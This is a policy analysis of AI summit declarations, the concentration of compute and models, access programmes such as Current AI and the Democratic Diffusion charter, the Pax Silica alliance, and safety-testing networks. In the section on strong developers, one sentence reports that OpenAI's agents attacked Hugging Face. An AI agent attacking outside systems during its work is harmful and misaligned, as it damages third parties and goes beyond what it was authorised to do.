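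### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover different matters. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The five American companies had also signed in Seoul.

The first commitment, on usage data, is meant to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills, productivity and the economy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. Governments have few other sources for this evidence, since the companies hold the records. But the companies also analyse the records, so outsiders will struggle to check what the companies leave out.

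The second commitment is to test models in more languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) described it as clear but non-binding, and as the first of its kind. Signatories can choose their own tools and test methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Two companies could therefore test the same language and get results that can't be compared.

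Fortune called the two promises "safety commitments", but the published descriptions mention no risk threshold and no circumstances in which a company would withhold a model. Testing in more languages could improve safety if companies check whether their safeguards work in Hindi or Tamil as well as in English. But a company could meet the commitment by measuring only how well its model answers ordinary questions in those languages.

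## What the declarations say about concentration of AI capability

Governments have addressed unequal access to AI in every summit declaration since Bletchley, but they have named concentration as a problem only once, in the Paris Statement of February 2025. Elsewhere they promised to help countries, small firms or researchers benefit more from AI. Such help may not reduce concentration, because a poor country can get better AI while the leaders pull further ahead.

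### The wording from Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, countries noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide", the gap in access to digital technology, and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". Both phrases come from development policy and are older than frontier AI. They describe what poorer countries lack and don't address how much AI capability the richest countries and companies hold.

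The UK government's chair's summary of the Bletchley summit records, near the end, that participants discussed "the risks of market concentration and the potential challenges of monopolisation". Countries had agreed to the declaration on the first of the two days, so nothing said on the second day could change it.

In Seoul, leaders called for cooperation to bridge divides "between and within countries", according to the Australian government's copy. The ministers were more specific, committing in paragraph 2.3 of their statement to "facilitating access to AI-related resources" for small businesses, startups, universities and individuals. They did not define these resources, which could be anything from time on a government supercomputer to a free online course. They also promised to safeguard intellectual property rights, so the clause puts no pressure on developers to share models they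 keep secret.

In their statement, the ministers also saw a need to help developing countries improve their abilities in AI "design, development and utilization". This is a more ambitious goal than access to AI, because a country that can only use AI still depends on those who design it.

The Paris Statement mentions concentration only once, in a priority on innovation. In the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, participants want to help AI innovation by creating the right conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". They presumably meant that innovation would drive recovery and development, though the phrase could literally mean that they object only to market concentration that does so.

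Placing the phrase under innovation also limits the reason for it to promoting innovation. Competition helps innovation because more firms try more ideas, but that is not a reason to object to a company keeping a far more powerful model for itself.

Participants at the AI Action Summit also stressed "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" and favoured open AI models. Diversity could mean more companies, more countries or more languages. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, endorsed the texts from the other three summits but not this one, so it has not endorsed a summit declaration that mentions market concentration.

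The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has a section headed "Democratizing AI Resources". In it, governments recognised the importance of making these resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries could "develop, adopt and deploy AI". They also said that removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure could help scientists use AI, and took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI. The section covers only price and availability. It does not use the word "concentration" or mention shared control over AI, which is often what "democratizing" means.

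### The two texts of autumn 2026

In the Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They could meet that aim without narrowing the existing gap. The aim also covers only access to benefits, and a country can benefit from a medicine discovered with AI without having any AI of its own.

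The leaders also wanted countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". That access would spread the ability to check models more than the ability to build them, but it could still reduce the advantage of developers, who often know much more than governments about what their models can do.

The international institution that the leaders wanted to explore would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, making a very capable model harder to keep secret. It would not stop a company or government from holding such a model.

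The November Paris Declaration opens with its signatories' shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", in the Dutch government's copy. A model can be widely available while a single company controls it, as is the case with popular chatbots. The signatories also see a role for existing networks in making evaluation methods and results more accessible across regions.

The developers' wish to preserve the benefits of open-weight models is also relevant to the concentration of AI capability. Releasing a model's weights reduces concentration more than cheap access does, because others can then run and change the model without the developer's permission.

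In the declaration, developers also promise to work on a governance structure with "independent oversight". The promise does not mention concentration, but it is relevant to control by a few people because a strong overseer could stop a chief executive from using an unreleased model for private ends. The developers did not say who would count as independent or what powers an overseer would have.

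| Text | Wording | Kind of concentration | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "digital divide", "development gap" | In a few countries | More AI capacity in developing countries |
| Seoul ministers | "facilitating access to AI-related resources" | Market, indirectly | Easier entry for small firms and researchers |
| Seoul leaders | "AI and digital divides between and within countries" | In a few countries | Unspecified |
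| Paris Statement | "avoiding market concentration" | Market | Unspecified |
| New Delhi | "affordability of and access to AI resources" | In a few countries | Cheaper resources for all countries |
| Call for Control | "without widening the gap between countries" | In a few countries | Wider access to expertise and evaluation |
| Paris Declaration | "widely available to all" | None clearly | More use of AI |
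| Paris Declaration | "independent oversight" | In a few people, indirectly | Checks inside companies |

### Access without a cap

Nearly all the declarations' clauses on concentration aim to widen access or share benefits. None caps how much AI capability a leading company or state may hold, for example by barring any company from owning more than a fifth of the world's AI compute. The Paris Statement comes closest because it aims to avoid market concentration, which would mean restraining the largest firms in some way.

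The severe-risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers planned to work on would restrict how dangerous a model any developer could release, whether it was the market leader or a newcomer. One company could still be far ahead of the rest while staying below the threshold, though its competitors might catch up if it had to stop there. Safety rules can also protect large firms, because a test costing $5 million would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup.

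Wider access can accompany greater concentration. Suppose a company has a million AI chips and a national research centre has a thousand. If a public programme doubles the centre's supply while the company triples its own, the centre can do more research than before, but the company's advantage grows from 1,000 to 1 to 1,500 to 1. Tripling is realistic, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. By that estimate, a country would have had to triple its own stock that year to keep its share.

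The ratio matters for some uses and not for others. A clinic that translates medical leaflets with AI loses nothing when a company elsewhere buys more chips. But a country defending its banks against cyberattacks needs AI that can keep up with the attacker's, and a startup needs AI that can keep up with its competitors'. Access clauses therefore help public services more than they help security or competition.

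### How concentrated compute and leading models are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where chips end up, partly from customs records. The main source for models is Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which Stanford HAI summarises in *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Quartz and the United Nations University have reported further figures from it.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
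| AI compute by country, chips since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Notable models by country | United States 50, China 30 | 2025 | Quartz |
| Notable models that came from industry | Over 90% | 2025 | United Nations University |
| Lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one | 2.7% | March 2026 | Stanford HAI |
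| Private investment in AI | United States $285.9 billion, China $12.4 billion | 2025 | Quartz |

The American and Chinese shares of compute leave about 18% for all other countries combined. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing powers, have only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The study adds that people can rent many of these systems remotely, so a computer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. A company in Nairobi can train a model on chips in Texas, but the company then depends on the owner's prices and on American law.

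China's share is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than chip ownership, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

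The company figures show who owns the chips rather than who uses them. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them as belonging to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they own very little compute even though they are among the companies with the most capable models.

Compute was less concentrated at the end of 2025 when counted by use. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing threefold. As an illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept up that pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The industry already spends close to $1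 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

The United States has about seven times China's compute, but its best model led China's by only 2.7% in March 2026. Compute alone is therefore a poor guide to who can build a good model. Compute matters more for how much work a model can do. If two countries have equally good models, the one with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies, for example to search for software flaws.

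The 2.7% figure predates the release of developers' current models, and it can't include models that companies keep for internal use. There is no public measure of how far a few people inside a company or government are ahead of everyone else. Outsiders are also losing some of the evidence they would need to estimate that lead. The United Nations University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their models or how long they trained them.

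### Three arguments against concentration

António Guterres told the 2025 Paris summit that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" (*Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*). He said a few companies and countries were racing ahead with record investments while most developing nations were left out. He warned that this "growing concentration of AI capabilities" could deepen geopolitical divides and create a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". He wanted large investments in digital infrastructure, training for workers and a global network to help countries build AI capacity.

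His complaint is about power, but his remedy, as in most of the declarations, is wider access. That would reduce concentration only if poorer countries built capacity faster than the leading countries, which the growth figures make unlikely soon. If he only wants every country to have useful AI, cheap models could achieve that even while the leading countries pulled further ahead.

He also needs a reason to worry more about AI than about other technologies that few countries make. Most countries buy their airliners from abroad without much harm. One difference is that an airline can keep flying a plane for some time after a dispute with its maker, whereas the owner of a model in a remote data centre can withdraw it from a whole country overnight. This argument is strong for hosted models but doesn't apply to open-weight models that a country runs on its own computers.

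Amba Kak was one of the few civil society speakers on the second day at Bletchley. She heads the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) argued that a few firms had accumulated data, compute, talent and capital, and that regulators had acted too late. She said the push for ever larger models would increase demand for products that few firms controlled, such as Nvidia's chips and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She wanted future summits to contest this concentration instead of reinforcing it.

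She argued that concentration harms innovation and national security and gives a few firms too much influence over democratic institutions. It also creates single points of failure in finance. For instance, if most banks relied on one model to assess loans, an error in that model could make them all misjudge the same risk.

Her argument about scale depends on large models remaining necessary. Since 2023, Chinese developers have come close to the best American models with much less compute, which counts against her argument, but the five largest owners of compute have increased their share of the world's total, as she expected. Her argument about democracy also assumes that economic size leads to political influence. This is plausible, because governments depend on these firms for expertise and computing services, but market shares alone do not prove it.

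Measures that limit corporate power can increase state power, so Kak's argument supports a government taking over a leading company's models only if that government is accountable.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, considered wider access to compute necessary but not sufficient. In *Reframing Impact*, an interview before the New Delhi summit, Tang (2026) gave the example of a country with powerful local servers whose models still follow the values of "Silicon Valley or of Beijing". Such a country has not gained power over how its AI behaves. Tang's argument is a direct criticism of the plan to democratise AI resources.

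Tang's argument holds only if control over a model can be separate from ownership of the chips that run it, as it often is. A country can run an imported model locally without being able to see how the developer trained it or to correct its behaviour. If the model is open-weight, local experts can change its behaviour, but only if the country has enough of them. Tang also wanted countries to measure the harm that foreign models do and refuse those that fail, which would require evaluators more than chips.

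Tang also distrusted centralised control by governments. She thought no ministry could monitor millions of AI agents, and wanted cooperatives, advocacy groups and other organisations to act as auditors. As evidence, she described Taiwan's response to fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Citizens deliberated online in March, the government published draft laws in May, and the laws passed in July. She said such advertisements then disappeared from social media. The example shows that a country without a leading AI company can regulate how people use AI. It is weaker evidence about frontier models because advertisements are public, unlike models inside a laboratory.

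### The case for a few strong developers

Others think that concentration can make AI safer. A large company can pay for safety research and protect its models from theft, and a regulator can watch five developers more closely than five hundred. This argument holds only if large companies spend their resources on safety, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the SaferAI review of company safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI scored far above smaller developers such as Cohere, but also above Amazon and Microsoft, which are much larger. OpenAI's resources also did not prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face.

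*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a more formal reason to prefer fewer developers. In its mathematical model of an AI race, each team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The level of precaution ranges from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that it avoids a disaster.

Suppose one team has a skill of 1.5 and its only rival has 1.0. The rival can score at most 1.0, by taking no precautions. The leader can therefore be sure of winning only if it keeps its own precautions below 0.5, which leaves a chance of disaster of more than 50%. With a skill of 2.1, it could take every precaution and still win, so a larger lead allows more caution. In the model, adding teams also tends to increase the danger, and letting teams know how well their rivals are doing can increase it too.

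This is a strong argument against a close race, but it assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in fifth place can also lose control of a model, and a team with a comfortable lead might use the lead to make money or gain power instead of taking precautions.

The political version of the argument is that democracies should lead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, build quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips, then share the benefits with more countries in return for their support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would leave time to work on safety. Anthropic would benefit from the policy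 Amodei proposes, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but does not refute it.

The argument holds only if the leaders are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead, and if they do slow down when safety requires it. A lead of 2.7% leaves little room for a pause, although the gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, partly because others would continue, and several American companies have weakened similar promises. These changes support the claim that close competition discourages caution, and they also show that companies in a leading democracy may not use their lead for safety.

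The argument for a democratic lead also assumes that rivals won't catch up by other means, but the smuggling estimates suggest that some chips get past the restrictions. Even in a democracy, voters have little influence over a model if a company's executives can use it without telling the legislature or the courts. The argument therefore depends on the kind of internal oversight that developers in Paris have only promised to work on.

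### What a cap would require

Governments have capped one another's strength before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their total battleship tonnage, with Japan allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The limits stopped a race in battleships, but competition moved to cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later.

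A cap on compute would have similar weaknesses. Developers could turn to more efficient training methods, as the navies turned to cruisers, and a country that felt the ratio was unfair might leave. Chips would also be harder to count than battleships because they are easier to hide. The highest estimate of the number smuggled into China is more than five times the lowest. A cap on companies would be easier to enforce, because a government can inspect firms in its own territory. But the government with the most leading firms would have to accept a disadvantage that its rivals might not share, and the United States has shown no interest in doing so.

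## Programmes to spread access, and alliances that restrict it

Since the Paris and New Delhi summits, governments have backed Current AI, a non-profit that funds open AI tools, and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, both meant to give more countries access to AI. Some of the same governments have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for advanced AI and keep sensitive parts of it from hostile countries. India has worked with all three.

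### Current AI

In Paris, governments launched a public-interest AI platform. It became Current AI, which started on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations as core partners. The nine country partners are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. India is not among them, although a footnote to the Paris Statement names it as a founding member of the platform.

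The founder, Martin Tisné, presented the project as an answer to concentration. He said in Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models or spread through open ones. French president Emmanuel Macron expected the project to diversify the market by giving many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power. The countries behind the platform also committed to identify their contributions by 30 June 2025, whereas the Statement's clause on market concentration gave participants no deadline.

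Current AI has been slow to spend its money. It awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon received $3.2 million, less than 1% of the sum pledged. France had put in €100 million, and the organisation hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

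The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and ways to audit AI systems. Current AI also worked with Bhashini, the Indian government's language unit, to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that answers questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. They showed a prototype in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*. In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks.

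None of this has much effect on who holds the most capable AI. The $400 million is about 0.14% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, and one of the funders, Google, is among the five largest owners of compute. The Next Web reported that chief executive Ayah Bdeir, when asked whether the $3.2 million in grants could make a difference, replied that "scale is not always the measure".

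She has a point about the people these tools are for. Farmers who want to know why a plant is dying need a model that understands their language, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. A device that works offline also keeps working if a foreign company withdraws its service. Current AI can therefore reduce dependence in particular places even if it never narrows the gap between countries.

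### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The charter came from a New Delhi working group of more than 30 countries, chaired by Saurabh Garg, the top official in India's statistics ministry. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) reports that the uneven concentration of compute, limited access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms came up repeatedly in the group's consultations. Governments therefore discussed concentration while preparing for the summit, but left the word out of the declaration.

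The declaration describes the charter as a way to widen access to the basic resources for AI, encourage innovation suited to local needs and make AI ecosystems more resilient, within each country's laws (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). The working group counted compute, data, models and talent among these resources. The charter is voluntary, so no country has to supply any of them.

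The declaration gives the charter no budget, secretariat or review date. The Trusted AI Commons, the New Delhi platform for safety tools, does have a small secretariat in India.

The main follow-up is MAITRI, which was still a proposal at the summit. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that Garg described it as a platform for shared access to compute, data and models. According to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*, an Indian official also announced that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries of the Global South. In May 2026, three months after the summit, Singh and Garg described the real work as only beginning.

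Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials from India's AI programme, argued for spreading access to AI in an article summarised in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. They wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity. They wanted developing countries to become "AI makers" instead of "AI takers". India has begun to widen access domestically, with a portal through which researchers and startups can use shared compute and a national store of datasets.

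The Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* lists three possible meanings of "diffusion": the number of people using AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, and the share of the economy that uses AI. A country that only uses AI built elsewhere could do well on the first and third. Vilas Dhar, speaking on a panel in New Delhi, compared diffusion to trickle-down economics and argued that institutions would have to intervene actively. Tisné, on the same panel, warned against half-empty data centres, so more compute is not always the answer.

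Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point out in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* that governments made no concrete commitments on open-source AI in New Delhi, while recent trade agreements, such as the one between the United States and India, oblige countries to let data flow freely and protect trade secrets. The rules that help large AI companies are therefore binding, while those meant to help everyone else are voluntary. They also fear that small countries will build open datasets in good faith, and that the largest companies will train on them without giving anything back.

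Their remedy is licences that require users of community datasets to contribute money or infrastructure in return. This could work where a community can find out who used its data and can afford to sue, but AI companies rarely disclose all their training data.

Countries are also getting access through agreements with the leading companies. In November 2026 Chile, one of Current AI's country partners, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on training civil servants, using AI in a ministry and helping startups. An American government export programme supports the partnership. Chile has not promised to buy anything. It may gain useful skills, but OpenAI will still own the models.

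### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

India joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit that produced the charter. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, had launched the group in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA. The European Union, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026. At a meeting that week, 35 signatories from governments and industry backed a statement on AI opportunities. However, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (ABC Color, 2026) noted that the group had so far produced only declarations of principle.

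Helberg presented the group as an alternative to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement. He thought the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could lead countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient systems, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. This view conflicts with the thinking behind the New Delhi charter. It would be wasteful for 90 countries each to build their own chip industry, but a country that builds nothing has to trust its suppliers.

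On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which refers to "super intelligence" throughout. A footnote defines the term as artificial intelligence for some participants.

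The signatories want to protect critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies. They defined critical infrastructure as the ports, energy, communications and digital platforms that AI supply chains depend on. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to those supply chains. A technology qualifies, for example, if its theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the participants.

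That definition covers more than dangerous technology. A better method for making chips would not help anyone build a biological weapon, but it could give a rival economic leverage. "Acquisition" also covers more than theft, because a hostile government can acquire an open-weight model by downloading it. The signatories did not mention open models or list any hostile actors, so each government can decide how far to restrict access.

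The declaration's signatories reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", such as the controls on selling advanced chips to China that the United States introduced in October 2022. The declaration itself does not ban any exports, but it may make restrictions under national laws harder to evade.

Their clearest undertaking is to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. This undertaking would score three out of five on the questions for reading a declaration, because it is clear who must act, the verb is "resolved" and outsiders can see whether the groups exist. It would miss the other two points because it has no deadline and no outside checker. The alliance that restricts access is thus only slightly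 firmer on paper than the programmes that spread it, but its members already have export laws and customs officers to act on what they agree.

### Coercive dependence and closed groups

The State Department said Pax Silica aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. It also said the group was not meant to isolate anyone, VOA reported. Dependence had already caused problems for some foreign carmakers, which had to pause production after China began requiring export licences in April 2025 for several rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

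But a country can reduce its dependence on China by relying more on the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* argued that the European Union had confirmed its existing place on Washington's technological periphery by joining. It quoted the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thought the Americans wanted to secure the entire AI business, from raw materials to paying customers. American companies also need memory chips from South Korea and specialised materials from Japan, so those two countries are better protected than members with less to sell.

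China objected the day after the signing. VOA paraphrased foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming "closed, exclusive groupings". The complaint about ideology does not fit the membership very well, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not democracies. The signatories, who call themselves "aligned partners", are linked mostly by their close relationships with Washington.

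The complaint about closed groups is more persuasive. None of the ten signatories is in Africa or Latin America, and the participants offer the "mutually beneficial access" in the declaration's preamble only to one another. But China's own licences for rare earths weaken its position as a critic, and no group can restrict access to a technology without excluding someone. The two governments were in any case preparing to discuss AI safety at a meeting between their presidents that week.

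### Where access and containment conflict

Most programmes for spreading AI pose no threat to security. A dataset of spoken Swahili, for example, does not help anyone attack a power grid. Wider access conflicts with security when it involves the most capable general-purpose technology, such as the best chips and models, because these can help an attacker as well as a hospital.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls. They had learned that a condition on use is hard to enforce once the recipient has the equipment.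 Model weights are even harder to control because the recipient can easily copy them.

A company that trains a model to write software may find that the model is also extremely good at discovering security flaws. The company can publish the weights, offer the model only through its own servers, or give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later.

| | Publish now | Company's servers only | Defenders first, then publish |
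|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital in a poor country | Can run and adapt the model if it has chips and staff | Can use it until someone cuts off access | Has to wait unless the company selects it |
| A criminal group | Can remove the safeguards | Has to get past account checks and filters | Has to wait, and finds fewer flaws |
| If the model proves more dangerous than expected | Nobody can recall the copies | The company can block users | The company can still cancel publication, but not afterwards |

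The arguments for publishing are substantial. Chandrasekhar and Ávila cite an estimate that consumers could have saved $24.8 billion a year by choosing open models over closed ones. With an open model, the hospital would not have to send patient records abroad, and no foreign company could switch off its system. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued for a project by Mozilla and the research institute Mila in September 2026, saying that open-source AI gives organisations more control over their technology and data.

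But the benefits of an open model reach people more slowly than its weights do. According to Mozilla, turning such a model into something a hospital or small business can rely on takes an engineering team and months of work, which is why the project is building ready-made software for them. A criminal group needs only a few skilled people and does not care whether the system is reliable. Attackers may therefore be able to use the model for a dangerous period before many defenders can.

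The harm from publishing the model depends on what else is available. Withholding it mostly deprives the hospital if anyone can already download an equally capable model, but publishing a model far ahead of every open one could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a serious attack.

Suppose publishing would save users $1 billion a year and a successful attack would cost $50 billion. If publication raises the annual chance of such an attack by one percentage point, the expected cost is $500 million a year, which is less than the savings. If it raises the chance by three points, the expected cost is $1.5 billion and the company should wait. Nobody can currently estimate that increase accurately enough to tell the two cases apart. The losses may also fall on a country that saved nothing.

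A shared severe-risk threshold would give companies and countries a common rule for deciding when to withhold a model's weights, though it would not remove this uncertainty. Without one, the company and its home government decide, and a country that wanted the model may suspect them of using safety as an excuse to protect a commercial lead. The San Francisco signatories' definition makes that suspicion more plausible because it includes both military danger and economic leverage.

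### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Several proposals would let more countries gain from advanced AI without giving everyone the most dangerous systems. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns.

MAITRI would share resources. A country could lend computing time in its own data centres instead of giving chips away, which would let it cut off anyone who used the time to train a dangerous model. But the borrower would then depend on the lender. Current AI mainly shares datasets and smaller models, which avoids most of this difficulty.

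Sharing access would mean cheap or free use of a model on its developer's servers. In the example, the hospital could check its software for flaws without holding the weights. The developer could reduce the hospital's dependence by signing a contract that promises a year's notice before ending the service, except in cases of misuse. A government could still order the company to stop sooner, so the company's home country would need to back the contract. The model could also run in secure data centres in several regions, though each new site gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

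Money is the safest benefit to share because it doesn't transfer any dangerous capability. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. Poorer countries could spend the money on their own priorities, but the companies would keep control of the technology, and nobody would receive anything unless profits grew that large.

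Governments could also make access part of a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the parties undertook to share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible. Dario Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies is somewhat similar, since the coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. But those countries would have to back one side in a geopolitical contest, rather than renounce a weapon and accept inspections as they do under the treaty.

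A deal based on safety would be easier for unaligned countries to accept. Recipients could agree to secure the models and report serious incidents in return for guaranteed access, whether or not they were allies of the United States. One risk is that the suppliers might not keep their promises. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other members complain that they have not done so. Countries that accept limits on AI would therefore have good reason to ask for a fixed amount of access, on fixed dates, before they sign.

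## The joint institutions the summits set up

The AI summits produced two lasting forms of cooperation: a network of AI safety institutes that test models together, and the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the research by independent experts. Separately, governments cooperate through the United Nations, and the United States and China cooperate with each other. None of these arrangements can force a company to hand over a model or a government to act on the findings.

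| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance on testing | No common budget |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 governments and organisations | Reviews of published research | Mainly the United Kingdom |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
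| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, academics and civil society | Discussion | As for the panel |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Warnings about serious AI incidents, once it works | Not announced |

### How the network began

The network goes back to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In it, ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together.

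Institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul annex but are not separate members. Kenya joined without having endorsed it. China and India are not members.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans for members to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can hold back any result it does not want to share. The statement has no budget, although governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the network's launch for research on AI-generated content.

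### A new name and a narrower purpose

Several of the bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members had agreed on this in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

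The purpose changed along with the name. In 2024 the institutes wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm. The British announcement of 2025 emphasises public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. Reliable measurement serves both aims, but an institute focused mainly on getting businesses to adopt AI may choose different tests from one focused mainly on finding dangerous abilities.

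The United States is still a member, although the Trump administration had turned against the language of AI safety. The network's new name may have made it easier to stay. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, an announcement from the American standards agency NIST, lists the testing practices the network has agreed on.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members had agreed on as of February 2026. They agreed, for example, that testers should define what they want to measure, let others repeat the test and report how uncertain the result is. They had not agreed on how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities, or on whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

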